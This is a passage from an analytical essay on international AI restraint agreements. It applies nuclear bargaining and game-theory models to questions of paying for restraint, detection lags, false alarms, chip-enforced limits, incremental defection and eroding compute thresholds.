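The models discussed so far assume that the recipient wants the weapon. But paying for restraint also gives states that don't want it a reason to pretend that they do. *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament* (Benson and Wen, 2010) distinguishes a "motivated" government, which values the weapon, from a "normal" one, which would not keep the weapon if it had one. The provider does not know which type it faces or whether that government has armed. It can attack, do nothing, or offer a payment for verified disarmament.

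Suppose a government is equally likely to be motivated or normal. The weapon is worth 20 to a motivated government, and the provider loses 60 if such a government keeps it. Attacking loses the provider 30 if the target has armed and 10 if it has not. With these values, the provider in Benson and Wen's model sometimes attacks and otherwise offers 20, which is enough for a motivated government to agree. A normal government also gets 20, although it would have disarmed for nothing.

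This pretence is risky because the provider may attack instead of paying. It also works only if the government keeps the provider unsure whether it is really arming. If the provider were certain to pay, the government could collect the payment without spending on arms, but a provider that expected this would have no reason to pay.

Offering benefits makes sense for the provider only if the weapon worries it a great deal and a moderate offer would persuade the government to forgo the weapon. Benson and Wen use this to explain American policy in the 1990s. The United States offered North Korea two nuclear power reactors, oil and security assurances in 1994, but apparently offered India nothing. In their account, India wanted the weapon more, so it would have required a larger offer, and an Indian weapon worried Washington less. This explanation fits the cases, but Benson and Wen infer both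 governments' motives partly from those governments' actions, so the fit is not a strong test of the model.

Inspections can verify that a state has disarmed, but not whether it needed to be paid to do so. In *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (2012), Benson and Wen let the provider see whether a government has armed, but not why. With the numbers above, both types now arm openly and the provider pays both for certain. If arming costs 12, a normal government spends 12 and collects 20 for giving up a weapon it never wanted. Benson and Wen conclude, revising their earlier view, that any payment a state could get through secrecy it could also get under inspection.

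The provider must pay more as the number of plausible claimants grows. If each claimant needs 8 a year and the provider would lose 18 from a real breakout, it is better off paying 16 to cover one genuine builder and one pretender it cannot tell apart. A second pretender raises the total to 24, and the provider would do better to accept the breakout.

Feigning ambitions may cost less in AI than in nuclear weapons, because a government that builds a large data centre in order to be bought out can afterwards use it for permitted work or rent it out. One response is to pay every member that accepts inspection, whether or not it has a programme. Benson and Wen point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which spent $114 million on technical cooperation in 2010, much of it on peaceful uses of nuclear technology. A standard benefit removes the reward for building first, but most of the money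 goes to states that were never going to build.

### Holding out for better terms

Even two states that know each other's costs and motives may take years to agree. Fearon shows why by modelling the bargaining that comes before enforcement. In his model, both states would accept either of two deals rather than have none, but they disagree about which is better, so each holds out until one gives way.

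Patience helps with enforcement but makes this bargaining harder. A benefit of 18 a year instead of 8 is worth an extra 100 to the recipient if δ is 0.9 and an extra 200 if δ is 0.95. A more patient recipient therefore has more to gain by holding out, and it also discounts the delay less.

Suppose an agreement creates a gain of 1 a year for the two states to divide. If they do not settle at once, the expected delay in years is

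D / (r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − D)),

where D is the difference between the two deals in yearly value, r is the yearly discount rate, and c₁ and c₂ are the yearly costs to each state of having no agreement. If D is 1 and each state loses 5 a year without a deal, the expected delay is one year at a discount rate of 10% and five years at 2%. If each loses only 1 a year, it is five years at 10% and 25 years at 2%.

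Fearon interprets the early Cold War arms race this way. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up its advantage without getting much in return. To Fearon, this suggests that Dulles expected a better settlement later and thought it was worth waiting for. Trade negotiations show a similar pattern. In the Kennedy Round, which ended in 1967, governments made their key concessions just before the American negotiators' authority expired.

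The result depends on states having only two deals to choose from. If states can propose any compromise and know how much each loses from delay, standard models predict immediate agreement. If they do not know each other's losses, long delays may return, because a state can hold out to show that it can withstand delay. Fearon offers the historical cases as illustrations, and notes that it is difficult to measure how much governments value the future.

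The MIRI draft AI treaty has no expiry date, which makes cheating less attractive but gives each state more reason to fight over the division of benefits, since that division could last for decades. A shorter agreement with regular renegotiation would lower the stakes of the first negotiation, but each renewal would reopen the dispute. A coalition can also pressure a holdout by threatening to go ahead without it, as France and Germany did with Britain in the 1980s. That would work poorly against China or the United States, since a treaty without either one would achieve little.

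Fearon's model also predicts that states will not bargain seriously over terms they do not expect to be able to enforce. American and Soviet negotiators made progress on limiting missiles only after satellites let each side count the other's. The absence of serious negotiations over AI restraint may therefore be due more to doubts about verification than to a lack of common interest.

### Which assumptions carry over to AI

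The basic bargaining logic does not depend on the technology. A provider must still value restraint more than the recipient values breakout, and a recipient that expects a better offer later still has reason to wait. But several other features of the nuclear models fit AI less well.

Spaniel's basic model assumes that the provider can see when building begins. A large data centre is visible from above, but an outside observer cannot easily tell whether it is training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. Better algorithms may also let a state reach the same capability with fewer chips, and AI has no obvious equivalent of a nuclear test to show that a programme has succeeded. AI bargains are therefore likely to resemble the models with hidden progress and hidden motives, in which breakout or conflict can occur even though a mutually beneficial deal exists.

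Preventive force is also less reliable. Bombing a data centre destroys its chips but not copies of a trained model stored elsewhere, and attacking a nuclear-armed state could harm the attacker far more than the breakout would. Force might still deter a weaker state with a few large facilities. Against a major power, the provider would have to offer benefits for restraint that a threat alone might otherwise have secured. The provider would also lose the punishment that makes late deals enforceable in Bas and Coe's model, which is a reason to seek agreement early.

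The nuclear models also assume that the benefits do not help the recipient build a weapon and that the gain from breakout stays the same while the agreement lasts. Stafford and Trager's model of shared technology does not make the first assumption.

The cost of building may matter most. A nuclear weapon earns no revenue, whereas a forbidden AI model might repay its training costs many times over. If so, an agreement saves the recipient nothing, and the two sides can gain from it only by avoiding some other loss, such as a catastrophe. In the earlier example of a leader and a follower, payments from 14 to 40 would satisfy both because the leader believed the high estimate of that risk. If it believed the low estimate, mutual restraint would be worth only 10 more to it than a race. The follower would still need 14, so no payment would satisfy both.

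## Late and uncertain detection

The basic constraint assumes that the provider notices a breakout at once. But a recipient that breaks out in secret keeps collecting benefits until the provider finds out and stops them. The provider may also never find out, or may punish a recipient that did nothing wrong. Each of these problems raises the benefit needed to deter breakout.

### How a lag changes the constraint

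Let the *detection lag* L be the number of years in which a violator still receives benefits. A recipient that breaks out gains G and loses only the benefits from year L onwards, which are worth δᴸ × b/(1 − δ) today. Complying is worth at least as much if

b ≥ G(1 − δ)/δᴸ.

With no lag, δᴸ is 1 and this is the basic constraint again. If G is 100, the smallest yearly benefit that deters is:

| Lag | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.7 |
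|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 30 |
| 1 year | 11.1 | 42.9 |
| 3 years | 13.7 | 87.5 |
| 5 years | 16.9 | 178.5 |

A three-year detection lag raises the required benefit by about a third when δ is 0.9 but almost triples it when δ is 0.7. Slow inspection is therefore a much more serious problem in a fragile treaty than in a stable one. The insecure government in the earlier example, with a δ of about 0.83, needs an annual benefit of 17 without a lag and about 30 with a three-year lag.

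Under the formula, faster inspection that cuts the lag from three years to one saves the provider about 45 a year when δ is 0.7, but less than 3 when δ is 0.9.

These figures hold G fixed, which is optimistic because a violator that stays hidden longer also gets further. If each undetected year adds 20 to G, the benefit required with a three-year lag and a δ of 0.9 rises from 13.7 to 21.9.

Nor does discovery come on a fixed date. Suppose inspectors have a probability q of finding a breakout each year, before the provider delivers that year's benefit. The required benefit is then

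b ≥ G(1 − δ)(1 − δ(1 − q))/q.

If the yearly chance of detection, q, is 25%, a violator keeps its benefits for three years on average. The required benefit is 13 at a discount factor δ of 0.9 and 57 at a δ of 0.7. Both are lower than with a fixed lag of three years, because the violator might lose its benefits as early as the first year and it values earlier benefits more.

Some breakouts may never come to light. If inspectors eventually find only half of them, the required benefit doubles, whatever the lag.

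### From first sign to cut-off

L is the total time the provider takes to detect the activity, attribute it, decide on a response and act. Suppose satellite analysts notice an unexplained building after eight months. Inspectors take five more months to establish that it houses a forbidden training run and who is behind it. The coalition takes another four months to agree on a response, and ending the contracts takes one. The lag is then 18 months, and better satellites could shorten only the first eight.

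Arms control officials have long distinguished between collecting information, judging whether cheating matters strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of START, the US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, that separated these steps.

How quickly an AI site would be detected depends heavily on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that outside observers can find most undisguised facilities with the capacity of about 10,000 H100 chips. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is unusual on a building of its size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hotel or hospital. At 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container. The 10,000-chip figure rests on a single study using public data, and intelligence agencies may do better.

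Deliberate concealment makes detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They estimate that roughly a million of about 20 million AI chips have no traceable owner. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds underwater data centres and training spread over many small sites as difficult cases.

The smallest clusters that satellites can reliably find are more than 600 times larger than the MIRI draft's declaration threshold of 16 H100s. At the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100s could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under two weeks. Even good inspectors might therefore discover such a run only after it had finished.

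The usefulness of a late discovery depends on what the provider wants to do with it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States has considered a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. Revoking benefits can work with later evidence because it punishes the violator without having to undo the violation. A violator discovered after three years still loses all its later benefits.

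But the punishment has to be large enough. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, examined whether the risk of detection is likely to deter a violator that does not expect the consequences to outweigh its gains. He discussed world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. Revoking the benefit is one such political reaction. It takes something from the violator but does not restore the injured country's security, so a provider needs other means to do that.

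Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and do not specify a response. Gan's model of an AI pause also covers the response, which in that model has to come in time.

### Gan's agreement game

If either the leader or the follower in Gan's pause secretly advances, the other has a limited time, the *response window*, to find out and restart its own programme. If it restarts in time, the breakout becomes an ordinary race; otherwise, the violator secures its advantage.

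Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally if both pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
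| It advances and the other does not answer in time | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Gan chose these values as illustrations, not estimates. Without monitoring, the values form a prisoner's dilemma. The threat to restart is credible because a country that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 by racing but only 0.6 by waiting.

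A country that breaks out gets 3.2 if it escapes timely detection and 1.0 if it does not. Compared with complying, it stands to gain 0.7 and to lose 1.5. It therefore needs good odds, and a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make breaking out worth no more than complying:

0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5.

Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of findings it would produce per month if a country were cheating. The chance of at least one finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For this chance to reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383/w. At the start of Gan's pause, both countries have windows of 12 months, so m must be at least about 0.032. Monitoring at this rate deters breakout even though it would take 31 months on average to find one.

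Each country must also be willing to pay for the monitoring, which costs each of them 27m in advance. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more to each than a race, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Deterrence requires exactly this much monitoring when the window is

0.383/0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months.

Gan calls this the critical window. If the window is shorter, deterrence costs more than cooperation is worth, so the countries will not agree to pay for it. With a 12-month window, the required monitoring costs each country 0.86 out of its gain of 1.5, so cooperation is still worthwhile. However, the follower's window shrinks during the pause as computing power grows.

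Monitoring that is just enough to deter a breakout still leaves an attempt with a 68% chance of success. A government might try anyway because it misjudges the odds or wants strategic control more than its rival realises. If an unanswered breakout were worth 4.0 to that government instead of 3.2, deterring it would take a 50% chance of timely detection. Over 12 months, that requires an m of about 0.058, slightly more than both countries would pay for.

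Gan also gives the level of monitoring, m, needed to keep a breakout's chance of success below a chosen limit. For a 10% limit and a 12-month window, m must be about 0.19, which costs each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. At the highest level of monitoring that both countries would pay for, a breakout still has a 51% chance of success. An agreement of this kind therefore depends on neither country wanting to break it, because the monitoring would probably miss a determined attempt.

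### When a cheater keeps its benefits

Gan's game has no conditional benefits, but one is easy to add. Suppose the leader gives the follower a benefit while both comply, which raises the follower's payoff from mutual restraint by 0.1 to 2.6 and lowers the leader's by 0.1 to 2.4. The leader now gains only 1.4 from cooperation and will accept an m of at most 1.4/27, or about 0.052.

If the follower forfeits the benefit as soon as it cheats, a successful breakout is still worth 3.2. The chance of timely detection needed to deter breakout falls from 32% to 27%. The follower's critical window falls from 6.89 months to 6.14, so the agreement can hold even if breakout is faster.

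If the follower keeps the benefit unless the leader catches it in time, a successful breakout is worth 3.3. The required chance of detection barely falls, to 30%, while the leader's willingness to pay for monitoring falls by 7%. The critical window rises to 7.00 months, so the agreement is slightly harder to sustain than it would be without the benefit.

The result is better if the benefit is cheap to supply:

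| The follower's critical window, in months | Benefit costs the leader 0.1 | Benefit costs the leader 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| No benefit | 6.89 | 6.89 |
| Follower forfeits the benefit at once | 6.14 | 5.81 |
| Follower keeps the benefit unless caught | 7.00 | 6.62 |

With these payoffs, a benefit that continues during cheating helps only if it costs the leader less than about four fifths of its value to the follower. Access to an already trained model could meet that condition, but a cash payment would not.

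The benefit also makes the leader more tempted to cheat, because the leader gains less from complying. When the benefit costs 0.1, the leader's critical window is 8.7 months. Gan assumes a 12-month window for the leader, so this temptation does not decide the outcome here, but it could between closer rivals.

A benefit that continues during undetected cheating rewards both compliance and cheating, so it deters only through the chance that the provider will stop it. The lag formula implies the same, because the violator collects L years of benefits on top of G. Gan's game may overstate the problem, because it is played only once and a follower that escapes timely detection never loses the benefit. If the follower's new capability eventually became obvious and the leader then ended the benefit, the critical window would lie between 6.14 and 7.00 months.

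The provider can reduce the problem by choosing benefits that a recipient has to give up to cheat. For example, a joint research programme might employ the engineers a secret project would need. The provider could also make each delivery depend on fresh proof of what the recipient's declared chips have been running. A recipient that diverted those chips could not supply the proof and would lose the benefit before anyone found the secret site. The proof requirement would not catch a recipient that used chips it had never declared.

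### False alarms

Gan assumes that every finding is true and says that allowing for false ones would require a richer model. But real evidence is ambiguous. For example, a heavy, steady electricity load may come from a forbidden training run, a cryptocurrency miner or a smelter. If the provider ends benefits on such evidence, it will sometimes punish a recipient that has kept its promise.

The standard model of this problem, from Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), describes a cartel whose firms agree to limit output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce. A low price may mean that a member has cheated or only that demand is weak. Whenever the price falls low enough, the firms start a price war, then return to cooperation after a fixed time.

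In equilibrium no firm cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. Although the firms could all work this out, they cannot agree to ignore low prices, because cheating would then be profitable. Likewise, a provider that excused every alarm because the recipient was probably innocent would remove the recipient's reason to comply.

False alarms weaken deterrence by reducing the value of complying. If δ is 0.9, a benefit of 10 a year is worth 100 to a recipient that can count on it. If false alarms give a compliant recipient a 10% chance each year of losing the benefit permanently, it is worth about 53.

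The provider can demand stronger evidence before it acts, but it will then miss more violations. Suppose a breakout takes one year and yields its gain once. At the end of each year inspectors apply a test that flags a violator with probability q and an innocent recipient with probability f. A flag ends the benefits for good. The smallest benefit that deters is

b ≥ G(1 − δ(1 − f))/(δ(q − f)).

With G at 100 and δ at 0.9, four illustrative tests give:

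| Test | Flags a violator | Flags an innocent recipient | Smallest b that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 11.1 |
| Lenient | 50% | 1% | 24.7 |
| Moderate | 70% | 3% | 21.1 |
| Strict | 90% | 10% | 26.4 |

The perfect test gives the same result as certain detection after a one-year lag. Among the imperfect tests, the moderate one lets the provider offer the least. The strict one catches the most violators, but it also ends so many arrangements in which no violation occurred that the provider has to offer more.

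A provider that offers a larger benefit can deter breakout with a milder punishment. With the moderate test and a benefit of 30, a ten-year suspension deters as well as permanent revocation does with a benefit of 21.1, provided that breaking out brings no special gain during the suspension. Temporary punishment suits cartels because prices recover when a price war ends. It suits AI less well if the suspension also frees the recipient from its restraint, because ten years of unrestricted development can't be undone.

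Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, found that checking more often can make cooperation harder. When partners observe each other perfectly, a lower interest rate, a shorter time between decisions and a shorter reporting delay all help cooperation. When their information is imperfect, a lower interest rate still helps, but the other two changes make cooperation harder if the interest rate is already low.

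Delaying punishment can help because it lets the provider pool evidence. Suppose inspectors take a reading every month, and each reading independently has a 5% chance of looking suspicious if the recipient is innocent and a 40% chance if the recipient is violating. If the provider punishes any suspicious reading, it will almost certainly catch a violator within a year, but it also has a 46% chance of punishing an innocent recipient. If it waits for the year's results and punishes only when three or more readings are suspicious, it has a 92% chance of catching a violator and a 2% chance of punishing an innocent recipient.

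This advice conflicts with Gan's response window, because the violator may win while the provider waits a year for better evidence. The provider can reconcile the two by requiring less evidence for steps it can reverse. One suspicious reading could be enough to send inspectors or prepare a restart. Ending the benefits permanently can wait for the pooled results, because losing them still hurts the violator even when it happens late.

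### Verification compared with limits built into chips

Another approach is to build the agreed limits into the chips, so that a party can't break them just by deciding to. In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) compare two kinds of agreement that could use such chips. Each chip would contain a secure processor able to prove what the chip had been running or to block certain uses.

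In a verification-based agreement, the chips let other states verify that their owner is complying. The owner can still break the rules, but the others will notice and can retaliate. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work, such as training above a set limit. The rules can change only if all or most participating states sign the change with cryptographic keys, so no government can switch them off alone.

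Built-in limits prevent a sudden exit, but they can also delay a state's response if its rival secretly finds a way round them. Under verification, the state can abandon the limits as soon as it discovers the breach, whereas built-in rules keep its own chips locked, and unlocking them may take considerable time. If changing the rules requires every state's signature, the violator could prolong the delay by refusing to sign.

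Aarne and Petrie express the comparison in a small model. Mutual compliance is worth 1 to each state, winning the AI race is worth W, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and p is the chance that the first state to defect wins a race that does not, compliance is stable when

W × (1 − d) × p < 1.

With W at 1.5 and d at 10%, p has to be below 0.74 for the agreement to hold. Aarne and Petrie think that rapid verification could keep p well below that, because the other side would respond before the defector had built much of a lead. Suppose p is 0.6 under verification but 0.8 under built-in limits, where the rival needs time to unlock its chips. Defection is then worth 0.81 under verification and 1.08 under built-in limits, so only the verification-based agreement holds.

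The result is sensitive to the value of winning. If W is 2, the limit on p falls to 0.56, which leaves almost no room for a first-defector advantage. The model also treats defeat by a rival and catastrophe as equally bad, although Aarne and Petrie expect that most states would prefer defeat to catastrophe. Correcting this would make defection more attractive.

A conditional benefit can make up for some of the slower response. If the benefit adds 0.1 to the value of mutual compliance and stops when a state defects, compliance is worth 1.1, more than the 1.08 from defecting under built-in limits. Aarne and Petrie mention a related incentive in the opposite direction, in which the state that is behind offers the leader concessions to join.

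Under verification, every state keeps large numbers of unrestricted chips, which it could turn to forbidden work as soon as the agreement failed. A collapse could therefore set off a faster and more dangerous race than if states had to unlock their chips first. In the model, this added danger makes defection less attractive and the agreement less likely to fail. If it raises d from 10% to 30%, the limit on p rises from 0.74 to 0.95.

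Aarne and Petrie conclude that a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable, as long as the verification works. They make an exception for a breach that would give a state a decisive advantage within a few hours, before any rival could respond. They did not consider such a breach very plausible in 2025.

The two approaches can also work together. A government might claim that a shipment of chips was lost when it had sent them to a secret data centre, and inspectors may be unable to tell whether the claim is true. If the chips need regularly renewed licences to operate, other states can withhold licences for the missing chips. An honest government loses nothing, since it no longer has the chips, and the provider does not have to decide whether to punish it.

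## Violations too small to trigger a response

In the cases discussed so far, a provider that discovered a breakout had an obvious reason to end the benefits. A recipient can avoid giving it that reason through *incremental defection*, which means breaking its promise in small steps. Some steps are too small for inspectors to notice, and others are visible but seem too minor to the provider to justify a response on their own.

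Better inspection helps only against hidden steps. Suppose a breakout takes 25 steps and inspectors have a 2% chance of noticing each one. The recipient then has a 60% chance of finishing undetected. Inspectors miss an average of 49 steps for every one they notice, so discovering even a trivial step is a reason to search through past activity. When steps are visible, the problem is whether others are willing to respond, and most of the theory concerns this case.

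### Salami tactics

This strategy is usually called *salami tactics*. *Salami Tactics* (Maass 2021) traces the term to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi boasted of having sliced away rival parties like a salami. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling thought that a child must have invented the strategy. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, then wades about, and soon the parents are shouting not to swim out of sight.

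Schelling argues that nobody can define a commitment in every detail. No country goes to war because a few drunken soldiers wander over its border, so every commitment has a threshold below which it does not operate, and usually neither side knows exactly where that is. An opponent can test the threshold with a small trespass, call it an accident if it meets resistance, and otherwise use it as a precedent for a larger one. Small violations of a truce can grow this way without there ever being an obvious moment to respond.

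The tactic can fail. Schelling thought the Soviet Union had used it in Cuba for a long time without realising that American patience was finite. Maass finds that it appeals most to governments when, among other things, retaliation would be damaging and the victim is unlikely to reverse their gains. Forbidden AI research meets the second condition well, since a provider cannot make engineers forget what they learned from an experiment.

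### Counting the running total

Suppose each of the 25 steps harms the provider by 4 and gains the recipient 4, so a full breakout harms the provider by 100 and gains the recipient 100. Revoking the benefit reduces the provider's payoff by 10. The benefit is worth 12 a year to the recipient, or 120 in present value if the discount factor δ is 0.9, which is enough to deter an open breakout.

A provider that judges each step separately never responds, because it would lose 10 by responding to a harm of only 4. The recipient completes its breakout and keeps the benefits. Raising the benefit from 12 to 50 a year would not help, because the recipient does not expect to lose it either way.

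The provider can instead announce that it will revoke the benefits once the total harm exceeds 10. If the recipient believes this, it will stop after two steps, because the third would bring the total to 12. The provider then suffers a harm of 8 instead of 100 and doesn't have to revoke anything.

The difficulty comes if the recipient takes the third step anyway. Revocation cannot undo the 12 already lost, so the provider has to compare its cost of 10 with the harm still to come. (Whether a provider would actually revoke is a problem for large violations too.) Assuming revocation makes the recipient stop, it prevents a harm of 88 if the recipient would otherwise take the remaining 22 steps, but nothing if the recipient would have stopped anyway. The recipient therefore has an incentive to apologise, blame an official and promise that this was the last time.

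A provider that intends to revoke the benefits may still delay. If it expects to revoke them two steps later, waiting adds only 8 in harm, less than the 10 it would lose by revoking them now. But two steps later, it will have the same reason to wait. Near the end, it has no reason to act at all, because revoking the benefits with two steps left would prevent only 8 in harm.

A running total therefore works only if the provider treats each waiver as a decision about all later steps. Hwang, an economist at the University of Colorado Boulder, reaches a similar result in a model of bargaining under threats. A party that gives in once reveals its weakness and gets worse offers afterwards. It may do better by setting a threshold beforehand and sticking to it.

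### Threats that might be carried out

Schelling also suggested that when a country's commitments are too vague to enforce in detail, it can cultivate a reputation for sometimes reacting when it need not, which makes loopholes less inviting. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004; journal version 2008) shows formally why a threat that only might be carried out can work where a certain one fails.

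In their model, a blackmailer threatens a war that would hurt both sides. If it can choose only between peace and certain war, its threat is not credible and it gets nothing. Now suppose it can take a visible action that leads to war with probability p. The victim pays as long as it expects every missed payment to provoke this action, and it stops paying for good if one goes unanswered. The blackmailer will then carry out the threat if

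(1 − p) × payment ≥ p × loss from war,

with both amounts measured per period. If the payment is 10 and the loss 50, the threat is credible for any p up to one sixth.

A provider can use the same device to protect restraint. Suppose each of the 25 steps carries a 10% chance that the benefits are permanently revoked. The provider's expected loss is 1, which is less than the harm from one further step. The recipient expects to lose 12 and gain 4, and has only a 7% chance of completing all 25 steps with its benefits intact. A government would be unlikely to decide at random, but it could refer every violation to a body it does not control, such as a legislature that sometimes votes to end the benefits.

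Small, certain penalties have the same advantage. Schwarz and Sonin compare a manager who can only dismiss a worker with one who can also impose lesser punishments, and find the second manager far more powerful. In the example, if the provider suspends the benefits for one year, the recipient loses 12 and the provider loses only 1, so suspension is worthwhile even in response to a single step.

Tolerated steps also strengthen the recipient's bargaining position. Schwarz and Sonin study a weaker country that buys peace from an aggressor, but the payments make the aggressor stronger, so its demands grow. Rising payments can still keep the peace if an extra unit is always worth the same to both sides. In one example, war would bring the aggressor 1 + c/(c + 1) per period, where c is what it already receives, and its demands level off at about 1.62. Peace can fail if each further loss hurts the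 weaker country more than the last. In another example, the payment needed rises by about 0.64 every period without limit, and the weaker country is better off fighting immediately.

Letting a recipient advance towards breakout is a concession of this kind. As in the earlier weapons example, a recipient can demand more when building costs less, and each tolerated step reduces what it still has to spend to finish. Once it has almost finished, there is hardly anything left to bargain over.

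### Limits that lose their meaning

An agreement on AI has to state its limits as numbers, and whatever falls just below them is permitted. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four give figures. These four ban training outright above thresholds that range from 10²⁴ FLOP, in the MIRI draft, to 10²⁷ FLOP. Two of them also cap the speed of chip clusters, one at 10¹⁹ operations per second and the other at 10²⁰, and both ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest permitted cluster would take about three years to reach that training limit under the lower cap and less than four months under the higher one.

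Limiting each training run or cluster separately has the same weakness as judging each step separately, because the total may be dangerous even when no single part is. An agreement could also count all of a member's training over a year. It could lower the maximum size of unmonitored clusters, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that this would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive.

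Counting cannot solve a further problem, which arises even if everyone obeys the rules. As algorithms and training data improve, developers need less computation to reach a given capability, so a run of permitted size achieves more every year. Estimates of the speed vary enormously:

- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds that the computation needed falls by a factor of about 1.6 a year if the amount of data and the size of the model stay fixed.
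- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets 16 to 60 by tracking the cheapest models to reach each level of capability between 2023 and 2025. Its forecast for the following year is about 20.

Barnett cites a range of 3 to 60. The consequences for a fixed limit are as follows:

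| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time until a run at the limit matches one 100 times larger at signing | Limit that would hold capability constant after two years, starting at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 9.8 years | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 10 times | 2 years | 10²² |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |

If Epoch AI's best guess is right, the MIRI draft would have to lower the threshold for its ban within two years to the level at which monitoring now begins.

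The low estimate is probably the wrong one for a treaty because it leaves out much of the gain from better data, and a provider cares about what a permitted run can do, whatever the source of the gain. But the high estimates rest on few models, and Epoch AI notes that developers can tune models to do well on the tests used to measure capability.

All these rates also come from years in which developers could keep using more computing power. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from the research group MIT FutureTech, attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains in the main stage of training to innovations that help more as training runs grow. Epoch AI describes a comparison in which a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. States held to a fixed scale would miss the additional gains that come with larger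 runs.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how much computation researchers needed to develop innovations used in leading open models, and concludes that caps on computation alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training, and would let members change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect.

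If progress makes a limit less meaningful, the provider has no violation to punish, but it may no longer want the bargain. Suppose restraint is initially worth 18 a year to the provider, and the benefits it gives in return cost it 8 a year. If progress halves the value of restraint every year, that value falls to 9 after one year and 4.5 after two, when it is less than the cost of the benefits and the provider does better to leave. A recipient that foresees this expects only two years of benefits, so it has less reason to comply from the start.

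Lowering the limit would make it effective again, but the recipient would be giving up more and could ask for more in return. The European Union's AI Act shows how contentious such revisions can be, although its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP triggers extra duties for developers rather than a ban. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed that threshold by the end of 2028. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to spare local firms. The European Commission can change the threshold without a vote of the full parliament, but *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that it had still not committed to doing so. France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, whereas the threshold for a ban meant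 to hold capability constant would have to be lowered.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes adjusting thresholds based on tests of what models can do. Under a treaty that requires consensus, any member that gained from the old threshold could block the adjustment. Members could avoid this by agreeing at the outset on a threshold that falls every year unless they all vote to stop it.

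Even then they would have to guess how low is low enough. The running-total rule assumed that everyone knew a breakout took 25 steps. Barnett argues that nobody knows how much progress or how many untracked chips would put AI beyond governments' control, and that they may find out only after losing it, so he recommends acting early. In the example, a provider that thought a breakout might take as few as five steps could not safely wait for the third step.

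### When a little cheating helps

Stafford and Trager (2022) suggest in *The IAEA Solution* that leaving room for slight cheating could help a bargain by drawing in a country that would otherwise refuse to join, without worrying the leader so much that it stays out. They add that large-scale cheating would require hiring and purchases that others would probably see.

In the earlier bargaining example, the recipient needed 8 a year and the provider would pay up to 18. If the provider tolerates minor cheating that is worth 2 a year to the recipient and harms the provider by 1, the recipient needs only 6 and the provider will pay up to 17, so the range widens from 10 to 11. If the same cheating harms the provider by 4, the provider will pay only up to 14 and the range shrinks to 8. The provider would then do better to forbid the cheating and pay the extra 2.

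Stafford and Trager test a harsher case, in which a country that is behind receives the leader's technology and can also do forbidden research in secret. It has to hide its discoveries until it is ready to compete openly, and the leader learns of the research only if it causes an accident. The deal can survive without any monitoring if the decisive breakthrough is far off, or if accidents are likely or severe. If secret research offers a good enough chance of reaching the breakthrough first, the country cheats, and a leader that expects this will not share anything. The result shows that imperfect monitoring does not necessarily prevent a deal, but it does not show that cheating helps, because the country has no reason to cheat in the deals that survive.

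The argument for tolerance also depends on the cheating staying small. A late report or a cluster slightly over the size limit does about the same harm each year, and a provider can reasonably overlook it. But forbidden research accumulates, so a provider that overlooks a little each year may eventually face a recipient only a few steps from breakout.

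## Benefits already delivered

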